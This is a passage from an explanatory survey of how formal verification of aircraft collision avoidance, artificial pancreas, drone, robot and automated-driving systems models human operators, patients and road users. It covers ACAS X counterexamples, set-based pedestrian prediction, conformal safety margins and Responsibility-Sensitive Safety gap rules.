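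A less visible gap is that the proof does not cover situations outside the procedure. If the modelled operator has no action to take, the checker stops searching that path, whereas a real operator would improvise, restart the task or give up. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and want future models to include such reactions.

Computing power, not evidence about operators, sets the limit on the number of mistakes. The search grows roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes allowed, and one small test model with a limit of eight used up 16 gigabytes of memory. The study also did not compare the generated mistakes with records of what operators do. Follow-up work makes the mistakes more realistic. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass derive them from operators misapplying their knowledge of when to do each step.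 In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang attach probabilities to them, which a specification such as "at most one in a million" requires.

### A tired drone operator

Adding probabilities to a model lets researchers estimate how much a person's condition affects the outcome. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a surveillance drone that flies itself between six waypoints while an operator steers the camera. If a picture is poor, the drone circles and she tries again. At some waypoints she also chooses the next road, and some roads pass through restricted zones where flying is dangerous.

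The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In the main example, she gets a good picture 90 per cent of the time under low workload and 80 per cent under high workload. After ten camera tasks she is tired, which lowers these figures by 30 per cent, to 63 and 56 per cent. If her workload can change with each attempt, she needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint when fresh and 1.7 when tired. Each extra attempt requires another circle, which takes 10 time units, compared with 60 for a stretch of road, so tiredness adds about 5 units per waypoint.

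The operator's choice of roads affects the plan much more. On a mission to three of the waypoints, the best plan used 8 units of fuel if she always avoided restricted zones. If she was willing to enter them, it went through a zone and used 5 units. When the software could trade safety for speed, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and made 0.75 zone visits on average, while avoiding the zones entirely took at least 1,040 time units.

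Feng and colleagues then dropped the probabilities for the operator's choice of road and treated her as an opponent. She could then send the drone around the same three waypoints forever, so it would never cover all six. To rule this out, they assumed that she leaves the choice to the drone with some fixed probability. If that probability was zero, a mission took about 3,500 time units in the worst case. They suggest a middle option, a set of probability distributions for her behaviour, which engineers would narrow where better data would improve the plan most.

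They had no data from real operators, so they used what they call "fictional numbers", chosen to agree with trends in human-factors research. One study they cite found that people watching for rare signals became less responsive after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of their initial rate. The 30 per cent drop for tiredness is roughly in line with this, but the accuracy figures and the choices of road have no such support. The results show that a plan can depend strongly on who the operator is, but they don't show how any real operator would perform. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016) is the journal version, and the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) repeats the example.

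### Pilots and collision warnings

Proofs of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X make much more precise assumptions about pilots. Airliners have long carried TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it, and according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a standards body accepted the new system in September 2018. ACAS X looks up its advice in a huge table of scores that its designers computed from a Markov decision process, but the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre.

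Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to check a version of this table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They assume that the pilot begins to respond within 5 seconds of an advisory and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity (*g*/4) or more until she reaches the advised rate of climb or descent. If the system strengthens an earlier advisory, they assume 3 seconds and *g*/3, because pilots typically comply better by then. During the delay, she may accelerate up or down at up to *g*/3. Her behaviour is nondeterministic within these limits, so the proof covers a pilot who climbs harder than advised.

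The specification is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. To prove it for an instruction to climb, the researchers take the lowest flight path the assumptions allow. They draw a flat cylinder around each point of the path, with a radius of 500 feet and reaching 100 feet above and below. Because the pilot's real path is never lower than this one, another aircraft that stays below or beside all the cylinders is safe from her, whatever she does within the assumptions. These positions form the "safe region" for that instruction. The researchers confirmed the argument with a theorem prover.

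The delay can take the lowest path well below the pilot's starting height. Suppose she is flying level when the system tells her to climb. In the worst case she first accelerates downwards at *g*/3 for 5 seconds, which takes her down 134 feet and leaves her descending at more than 3,000 feet a minute. Stopping that descent with an upward acceleration of *g*/4 takes another 6.7 seconds and 179 feet. She therefore starts to climb almost 12 seconds after the instruction, from 313 feet below her starting height. Few pilots would do this, but the proof has to cover it.

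A pilot who responds more slowly than the model allows can be in danger even if she otherwise behaves normally. Suppose another aircraft at her altitude will be within 500 feet horizontally in 11 seconds, and the system tells her to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If she flies level for 5 seconds and then accelerates into the climb at *g*/4, she will have climbed 111 feet by the end of the 11 seconds, which is just enough. If she waits 8 seconds, she will have climbed only 36 feet.

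*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes radar recordings of how pilots in the Boston area responded to TCAS. Only a small minority responded as promptly and strongly as the system assumed, and some manoeuvred in the opposite direction. A pilot may have good reasons for this, such as seeing the other aircraft or having an instruction from air traffic control, but even then the safe region does not cover her encounter. ACAS X allows for some of these deviations, since its table records whether the pilot appears to be following the previous advisory.

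### What the search of the table found

The theorem concerns safe regions, so the researchers separately checked whether the table's advice respects them at all 648,591,384,375 points of the table. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the safety condition but some other advice would have passed.

The remaining 97.7 per cent were not all safe, since they include points where no available advice passes, for example because the aircraft are already too close. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted these points separately for the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was in force. With a 3-second delay and accelerations of up to *g*/3, they found 15.0 billion counterexamples (7.6 per cent) and 11.6 billion points where no advice passed (5.9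 per cent).

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards an aircraft 1,200 feet higher that is descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass through each other's altitude well before they met. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys immediately levels off into the path of the other aircraft and comes within 67 feet of its altitude about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to correct.

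The designers objected that many counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often gives mild advice early and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging, to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. The proof, however, assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore accepted advice that a later advisory could still correct. This reduced the counterexamples from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. The table shows four of the sixteen combinations they tried.

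| Delay before responding | Freedom to vary vertical acceleration | Counterexamples | Points where no advice passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | 266 million | 11.0 billion |
| None | Large | 399 million | 11.0 billion |
| 5 seconds | Almost none | 32 million | 11.6 billion |
| 5 seconds | Large | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

With a delay of 5 seconds, assuming the pilot has more freedom multiplies the number of counterexamples by 28, even though the aircraft and the table are unchanged.

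A pilot who flies steadily produces fewer counterexamples if she responds late. A point counts as a counterexample only if better advice exists, and the fourth column shows that a late response leaves more points where no advice is provably safe. The lower count in the third column is therefore not evidence that ACAS X works better with slow pilots.

In one of the corrected counterexamples, both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft is 300 feet above the pilot's but descending faster. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to respond and can follow a new instruction only after 7 seconds, even the strongest order to descend comes too late. An initial instruction to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

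Both studies model the pilot of the other aircraft far more crudely. She flies in a straight line at constant speed, does not react, and has no collision-avoidance system. Real pilots may both manoeuvre at once with different information, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach to games, which can represent two pilots whose actions interfere with each other.

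The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and covers only the points stored in the table, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking each advisory against the safe regions during flight and replacing any that fail. This would also cover the states between the points, but the replacement is provably safe only if the pilot responds in time.

### Separating a patient's body from her habits

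In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, and too much injected insulin can lower blood glucose to a dangerous level. An artificial pancreas measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically. To verify one, researchers model the patient's body and habits separately. The body model uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food, with parameters that differ between patients. The habit model describes when and how much the patient eats, and whether they exercise.

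Modeling a patient's body separately from her behavior is useful because the evidence for each comes from different sources. Clinical measurements can show how quickly a patient absorbs insulin, but not whether she will skip a meal. The UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers, supplies a population of virtual patients, each defined by a set of physiological parameters. The experimenter decides what these patients eat, so a controller that succeeds with all of them may still not have been tested on varied eating habits.

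In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017) ran the actual software of an overnight controller against simulated patients and searched for conditions that led to glucose levels that were too low or too high. They used the failures they found to propose changes to the software. A search like this can miss failures, so finding none would not prove that the controller is safe.

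*Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (Paoletti et al., 2017) uses survey data to build sets of possible meals and exercise. Its controller plans for the worst case in the set, so the patient does not have to announce meals. Tests on virtual patients show how the controller performs with meals like those in the survey. However, a survey of the general population mostly describes people without type 1 diabetes, and people forget snacks when they report what they ate.

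Modelling a patient's body and behaviour separately can miss connections between them. Low glucose makes people hungry, and a patient who feels it falling may eat something sweet straight away. A model that draws meals at random, independently of glucose, will almost never include a large snack at that moment. A behaviour set that allows a meal of any permitted size at any time includes this case, but it also makes the controller plan for unlikely ones, such as a large dinner at three in the morning.

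### Robot users

Recorded behaviour can replace some of the guesses in a model of a person. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) includes an example in which a wheelchair's user and software share the steering, and the wheelchair has to reach its destination without hitting an obstacle. The researchers recorded a person's commands in a simulation. They then built a probabilistic model of the user with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for goals that would explain the commands. From this model, they computed a corrected way of steering and a strategy that the software blends with the user's commands.

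This human model is based on better evidence than the drone operator's invented accuracy figures, but the recordings were made before the software began correcting the wheelchair's steering. Once it does, the user may relax and steer less carefully, or push harder against a correction she dislikes. Further recordings could improve the model, particularly if they were made while the software was correcting the steering.

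Robots in hospitals and care homes also have to allow for people who get tired. Lestingi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, modelled people who tire as they walk, recover when they rest, and behave with some randomness. The group later added human errors. A tool estimates the probability that the robot completes its task. If the estimate is too low, the designer can change the scenario, for example by letting a patient rest on the way.

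The tool simulates many random runs instead of exploring every state, which makes detailed models of the body manageable but weakens the result. By the 3/*N* rule applied earlier to observations of the charging street, setting an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of failure requires about three million runs without a failure. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about how people tire and recover.

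### Human models that someone can check

These studies are better at finding flaws than at ruling them out. An afternoon in a simulator may be enough to find one person who could plausibly act as a counterexample describes, while a guarantee requires evidence about everyone who will use the system, including people who are tired, badly trained or frightened. Faster computers could allow the radiation study to cover eight mistakes instead of four, but that would not establish whether operators make the kinds of mistakes the software generates.

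The assumptions are easiest to test when they concern actions that can be recorded. Radar data show pilots' response delay and acceleration, so researchers could compare actual delays with the assumed 5 seconds. An operator's accuracy with a camera could be measured from training logs. A pilot's expectation that the aircraft will level off can't be observed until she acts on it, so a runtime monitor could not detect that her beliefs had departed from the model. Proofs that depend on beliefs therefore need either interviews and simulator studies or a design that is safe even when the belief is wrong, such as an autopilot that never climbs past the selected altitude unless the pilot explicitly tells it to.

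## Experiments and datasets: how well models predict people

Road traffic is a good place to test models of people because cameras and laser scanners record the positions of pedestrians and drivers several times a second. Researchers can then check whether a model would have allowed each recorded movement.

### Where a pedestrian could be in two seconds

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed "set-based prediction" for automated cars, which computes the area another road user could reach in the next few seconds. A planned path passes the check if the car can follow it to a standstill without touching any of these areas.

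*Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, starts by assuming that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared and moves no faster than 2 metres per second, the speed at which people change from walking to running. At a constant velocity, a woman walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 2.8 metres further on in two seconds. Accelerating at up to *a* in any direction for time *t* can shift her from that point by at most ½*at*², here 1.2 metres, so she must end up between 1.6 and 4 metres ahead. The speed limit reduces the maximum to 3.7 metres. The program then adds the width of her body and the measurement error.

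Each limit gives an area that contains every movement allowed under that limit, so the overlap of the areas contains every movement allowed under all of them. Engineers can therefore add assumptions to shrink the predicted area, and the prediction stays sound as long as each assumption is true.

Most of the others come from traffic law. The program predicts that a pedestrian will keep off the roadway except at crossings where she has priority. If she steps into the road anyway, it predicts that she will stop as soon as she can. If she goes farther than that would allow, it predicts that she will cross by the shortest route.

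Physical limits alone are almost useless for predicting where a car will go. A driver who can accelerate or brake at 8 metres per second squared in any direction could be 36 metres from the expected position after three seconds. Koschi and Althoff (*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, 2020) therefore assume that drivers use the proper lanes, exceed the speed limit by at most 20 per cent, do not reverse, and leave a safe gap when they merge in front of the automated car. They also add "phantom" road users wherever someone could be hidden from the sensors.

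When a road user breaks one of these assumptions, the program loosens or drops it for that person. This works like a runtime monitor. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT* page, the predicted area then grows, leaving the automated car less room to drive in.

### How often people left the area

Koschi and colleagues tested the physical limits against the recorded movements of 11 pedestrians seen from a moving car and 389 in a Zurich street. The predicted areas contained every recorded position. But the acceleration limit came from the same Zurich recordings, so the larger test was partly circular.

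The test also covered only people who were walking. Suppose the woman in the example stops within half a second to look at her phone. She decelerates at 2.8 metres per second squared, almost five times the limit, and ends up about 1.25 metres short of the nearest position the model allows. A car on course to pass just behind her would then be heading towards her. Even among ordinary walkers, up to 0.75 per cent could still breach the limit, by the 3/*N* rule, given no breaches among the 400 people tested.

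The prediction's assumptions held less well in open traffic. In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The table gives the share of predicted road users who broke each assumption.

| Assumption | Share that broke it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians accelerate at 1 m/s² or less | 6.91% |
| Pedestrians move at 2 m/s or less | 5.83% |
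| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at 8 m/s² or less | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles exceed the speed limit by at most 20% | 0.21% |
| Motor vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% |
| Motor vehicles keep to the road and permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Cyclists keep to the road and permitted lanes | 31.07% |

The program made 163,715 predictions for detected road users in 29,818 planning steps, so the figures presumably count the same person many times. Koschi and Althoff attribute most breaches to measurement errors or to gaps in the map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist. In other cases people broke the rules, but the figures do not list these breaches separately. Both kinds matter because the car plans with the positions it measures.

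The planner failed to find a safe path "only in a few situations". In one, the map had not recorded that the BMW had right of way over an oncoming vehicle, so the prediction let that vehicle cross the BMW's lane. The authorities had not yet approved automated driving with this system, so the planner worked on the recordings afterwards, and nobody on the road had to respond to its paths. In a separate test in a car park, a self-driving BMW used the predictions to stop for a pedestrian and drive on once he had moved away, but it was travelling at only 2 metres per second.

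In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff add fallback manoeuvres to the method. Althoff says in a 2020 TUM press release that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. This is encouraging evidence that the predicted set leaves the vehicle enough room to drive, but simulated traffic cannot show how often real drivers leave that set.

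Other researchers shrink the areas with data instead of rules. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) groups recorded pedestrians by what they were doing and predicts the movement of the person ahead from the group with the same behavior. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2024), uses a neural network for the grouping and finds the baseline method clearly too conservative. The smaller areas depend on correct classification, because a pedestrian whom the software classifies as waiting may leave the predicted area at her first step if she crosses.

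### Widening a prediction that has started to fail

A robot can also predict what a person will probably do, and make its predictions less specific when she does something else. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) models a person who is heading for a goal and usually chooses moves that bring her closer. The probability of a move *u* from position *x* is proportional to e^(β*Q*(*x*, *u*)), where *Q* measures how well the move serves the goal. She almost always takes the best move when β is large, and every move is equally likely when β is zero.

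Psychologists read β as a measure of the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, since a person who seems irrational may be avoiding a puddle that the robot cannot see. After each move, the robot multiplies its belief in each value of β by the probability of that move under that value, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose there are four possible moves and two values of β. Under the high value, a step towards the goal has a probability of 97 per cent and each other move has a probability of 1 per cent. Under the low value, each move has a probability of 25 per cent. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two values.

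| Observed so far | Belief in the high value | Predicted chance of a step left next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 13% |
| Three steps towards the goal | 98% | 1.4% |
| Then one step left | 70% | 8% |
| Then another step left | 9% | 23% |

After two unexpected steps, the robot allows for almost any behavior in the model. The actual system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

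Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that either adapted β or kept it fixed at a high or low value. When people walked straight to a known goal, adapting β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the adaptive drone kept further away from them and arrived sooner than either fixed-β drone. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

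A later study, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), applies the idea to a driver who runs a stop sign. The prediction software predicted that he would wait, because the cars around him were waiting. An automated car was approaching at 21 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes about 28 metres when braking at 8 metres per second squared. The car detected the danger 47.8 metres before the line when it tracked its confidence in the prediction, but only 5.83 metres before the line when it did not, and in that case it crashed.

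The safety certificate is weaker than these results suggest. The drone accepts a path if the chance of a collision is at most 1 per cent at each moment, and Fisac and colleagues use the highest of these chances as an estimate for the whole path. That figure is only a lower bound on the path's risk, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. Over twenty moments at 1 per cent each, the total risk could be as high as 20 per cent. They point out that the drone keeps replanning, which reduces the danger but does not provide an upper bound. Even at zero confidence, the model spreads its predictions only over the moves it contains, so a model of walkers does not allow for someone who starts to run.

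Slow computation used to limit the method to one or two people and slow robots. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran it on a graphics processor, updated the predictions 125 times a second, and tested a robot among several people. One of their planners heavily penalises any step with a collision probability of 10 per cent or more, but does not rule such steps out.

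### Turning past errors into a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction starts from the errors a predictor has made and needs no theory of why people move as they do. Lars Lindemann and colleagues used it in 2023 for planning among moving people. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, a paper Lindemann co-wrote, set out the procedure:

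1. Predict the paths of *N* recorded pedestrians whom the predictor has not seen before.
2. For each one, note the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take number (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted failure rate.
4. Make the car keep this extra distance from the predicted path of the next pedestrian.

With 99 recorded pedestrians and an α of 10 per cent, the extra distance is the 90th smallest error. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the first 90 is at least 90 per cent. This holds however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor makes the distance larger.

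This is a guarantee from a finite amount of data, which is rare for models of people. But a safety specification might require a failure rate as low as one in a million, and the procedure would then need at least 999,999 recorded pedestrians. With fewer, the required distance is infinite.

The 90 per cent is also an average over everyone. If 5 per cent of pedestrians are children, the method could cover 92 per cent of adults and only 52 per cent of children and still meet its target. A specification that protects each person would need separate recordings of children.

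### When the pedestrian reacts to the car

The ranking argument requires the next pedestrian to resemble the recorded ones, but a car that uses the new safety distance drives differently, and pedestrians may respond to that. The Lucas critique is the same objection applied to economic policy.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. The target was 90 per cent coverage. When they calibrated the distance once and kept it, coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after every change to the car's plan, coverage was also near zero at first and recovered only once the plan had settled. The coverage guarantee therefore no longer held, although leaving the predicted region does not necessarily mean a collision, particularly for a pedestrian who backs away.

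Their repair begins with a distance large enough to be safe under any plan and reduces it in stages. It uses a number κ, the most that other people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the distance. In a second simulation, with drones, the first distance was 8 metres and κ was 0.6. The observed errors required only 1.31 metres, but reducing the distance straight to 1.31 would have changed the drone's flight a great deal, so the method reduced it to 3.82. This reduction of 4.18 metres could shift the others by at most 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 metres, and 1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82. After five rounds the distance was about 1 metre.

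In both simulations, the repaired method kept its coverage at or above the target. With real pedestrians, κ would be hard to find. The method assumes that people respond in proportion to a change, but someone may ignore a car at 2 metres and jump back at 1.9. It also needs many encounters under each plan; the pedestrian study used 1,000 per round.

Miss rates can be above or below their target, as Binny and Dixit (2025) found in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, which simulated vehicles avoiding one another. When three vehicles all used conformal safety distances, a single calibration missed 40.4 per cent of positions against a target of 10 per cent. When only one of two vehicles used them, it missed 0.3 per cent against a target of 15 per cent, but that vehicle kept so far away from the other that it sometimes got stuck, and it completed 90.5 per cent of its trips.

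Repeated recalibration reduced misses with three vehicles to 11.0 per cent, or to 7.1 per cent when Binny and Dixit also retrained the predictor each time. With two vehicles, it raised completed trips to about 97 per cent. But in the three-vehicle case without retraining, the distances began to change again when the procedure ran for longer, so stopping at the right moment was partly luck. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust form of conformal prediction with generative models to plan under changed conditions. The failures and repairs that Mirzaeedodangeh's and Binny's teams report all come from simulated road users and drones with programmed or trained reactions.

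### How drivers treat automated cars

There is less evidence on how people really react. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that drivers might become more aggressive around automated vehicles. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) used an eleven-item questionnaire to ask 998 drivers in China and South Korea whether they would. In both countries, drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers. Men and younger people reported more aggressive intentions than women and older people, and Chinese drivers more than Korean ones.

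A questionnaire measures what people say they would do, and few of those drivers are likely to have had much experience with automated cars in 2020. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes field studies in which people harassed cars that looked driverless but were controlled by a hidden person. According to Gizmodo, Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, said that drivers followed the company's cars closely and sometimes refused them right of way at four-way stops. These reports show that such behaviour happens, which is enough to include it in a behaviour set, but they don't show how often it happens.

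Researchers also disagree about why people would behave differently. In a lecture, Liu (2022) contrasts two hypotheses, that people either apply the manners they use with other humans to machines without thinking, or notice that a machine is not human and treat it accordingly. Records of ordinary traffic would be a fair guide to how people treat automated cars only under the first hypothesis. Under the second, behaviour could also keep changing as people learn what they can get away with around the cars.

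A change of this kind would undermine an assumption that the Munich method depends on. On multi-lane roads, the automated car has enough free space only because the method assumes that passing drivers won't merge directly in front of it. Someone who knows that the car will always brake has a reason to merge there. The program can drop the assumption for a driver once he cuts in, but dropping it for everyone in advance would remove much of the free space.

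### Learned simulators of people

Much more detailed models learn from large records of human behaviour and can imitate individuals. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. When tested on new participants, Centaur gave a typical probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had built for each task. These probabilities correspond to average errors, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, of 0.44 and 0.56.

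Critics have tested whether Centaur arrives at its predictions in a human way. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with misleading ones. In some tasks Centaur still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it had picked up patterns in the data without understanding the task. This is a problem for safety work, because testing a new plan is like giving the model a new instruction. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur make whole series of choices by itself, and its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. Predicting someone's next choice from their real past choices is easier than simulating them for an evening, because the model can correct its predictions after each real choice.

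*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched about 69 per cent of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers, so the model matched their answers 85 per cent as well as they did.

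Attitude surveys may overstate how accurately such simulations predict people. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) built language-model copies of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the copies with the originals in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their copies averaged only about 0.2. The copies also varied less than the people did, so a simulated street would contain too few unusual residents.

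Driving simulators imitate how road users move. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues described in 2023, a model receives about one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score, which has an upper limit of 1, depends on how probable the recorded speeds, distances and collisions are, judging by those versions. The best entries in 2025 scored a little under 0.8. But 32 versions are too few to assess rare events. If a simulator produced a dangerous manoeuvre once in a thousand runs, it would be absent from all 32 versions 97 per cent of the time, and the score could hardly differ from that of a simulator that never produced it.

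### Accurate on average, wrong about the rare case

The same difficulty affects any score that averages over ordinary behaviour. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 runs into the road without looking, and a simulator puts the chance at one in 100 million, a thousand times too low. This adds only about 0.00006 to the simulator's average error on the scale used for Centaur, whose whole advantage over the psychologists' models was about 0.12. The mistake would be too small to notice in the average, and training that minimises the average would do little to correct it. A verifier that used the simulator as its world model would approve plans based on this underestimate. More simulated runs would not help, because they would only estimate the simulator's incorrect probability more precisely.

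A simulator can still help find behaviour that a set has left out, since this does not require correct probabilities. Engineers can simulate many people, check every movement against the behaviour set, and examine those that fall outside it. They can specify unusual people, such as a drunk pedestrian or a lost child, to make up for the simulator's lack of variety. Suppose a simulated child walking at 1.4 metres per second drops a toy, turns around, and a second later is walking back for it at the same speed. This takes an average acceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared, far above the set's limit of 0.6. An engineer can see that a real child could do this, and enlarge the set, without knowing how often it happens.

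## Deployed systems: assumptions about people written into standards

Engineers seldom have to decide from scratch what a driver or a factory worker might do, because companies, regulators and standards committees have already set limits on what to assume. These limits are coarse, often a single speed or rate of braking. But cars, machines and power grids use them in operation, which provides evidence from real use that simulations cannot.

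### How far to stay behind another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), its inventors, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, accept that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. A car surrounded by others cannot escape if one swerves into it, and a car that had to avoid being surrounded would have to stay parked. The inventors instead aim to guarantee that the automated car never causes a crash. They base this guarantee on the "duty of care" in tort law, which they read as requiring drivers to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything others could physically do.

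The simplest rule sets the gap to the car in front. Suppose the front car is travelling at speed *w* and suddenly brakes at a rate *c*, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The car behind is travelling at speed *v*. During its response time ρ it may even speed up, at a rate of up to *a*, and after that it brakes at a rate of at least *b* until it stops. The safe gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*,

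or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. It is enough to compare where the two cars stop. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap keeps shrinking once the two speeds are equal, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars are standing still.

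Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, about 65.4 in total. The gap it needs then depends on how hard the human driver ahead might brake. The last column of the table assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap.

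| Hardest braking ahead | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Instant stop | 65 m | 1,020 |

If the engineers assume that the driver ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the automated car speeds up first, then brakes at only 4 m/s², and hits the car ahead at about 29 km/h. The automated car is unlikely to behave this way, so in practice it would probably avoid the crash. Cautious assumptions about the automated car can therefore partly make up for an optimistic one about the human driver.

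The rule requires the rear car to respond in this way whenever the gap becomes too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that the rear car then never hits the car in front at any point in the journey. The car can apply the rules to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so the verifier need not check every combination of drivers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel, leaving the control choices nondeterministic.

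A theorem prover cannot show whether the assumed limit on acceleration and braking should be 6 or 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose it, because a higher limit covers more real drivers but requires automated cars to leave more room. The available data favour 8 m/s². In the Munich test drives, only 0.03 per cent of predictions for motor vehicles failed because the vehicle accelerated or braked at more than 8 m/s². A limit of 6 m/s² would exclude the emergency stop of the "competent and careful" driver in UN rules, who brakes at 7.6 m/s². A good car on a dry road can brake harder than even the 8 m/s² limit.

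Engineers can also shorten the gap without assuming anything more about people. If they can guarantee that the following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of 22 metres is enough even when the car ahead brakes at 8. They can test their own car's brakes much more easily than they can predict what another driver will do.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars must consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road. She could jump in front of a passing car at any moment, but human drivers rely on their experience of what pedestrians usually do. The standard therefore calls for bounds on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour rather than on all possible behaviour.

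Developers still have to choose values for these assumptions. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and check them against the safety model's output. The working group's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (IEEE, 2022) covers what researchers had measured. These documents make the choice more systematic, but two companies could follow the same standard and still make different assumptions about pedestrians.

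"Reasonably foreseeable" also mixes how often people do something with whether they ought to. Speeding is illegal but common, so a sensible model has to include it. A pedestrian lying in the road at night may have done nothing wrong, but a developer might leave this case out because it is so rare. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), both RSS and the Munich group's set-based prediction exclude behaviour for which the other person alone would be responsible. A specification limited to crashes the car causes then does not cover injuries to a pedestrian who was at fault.

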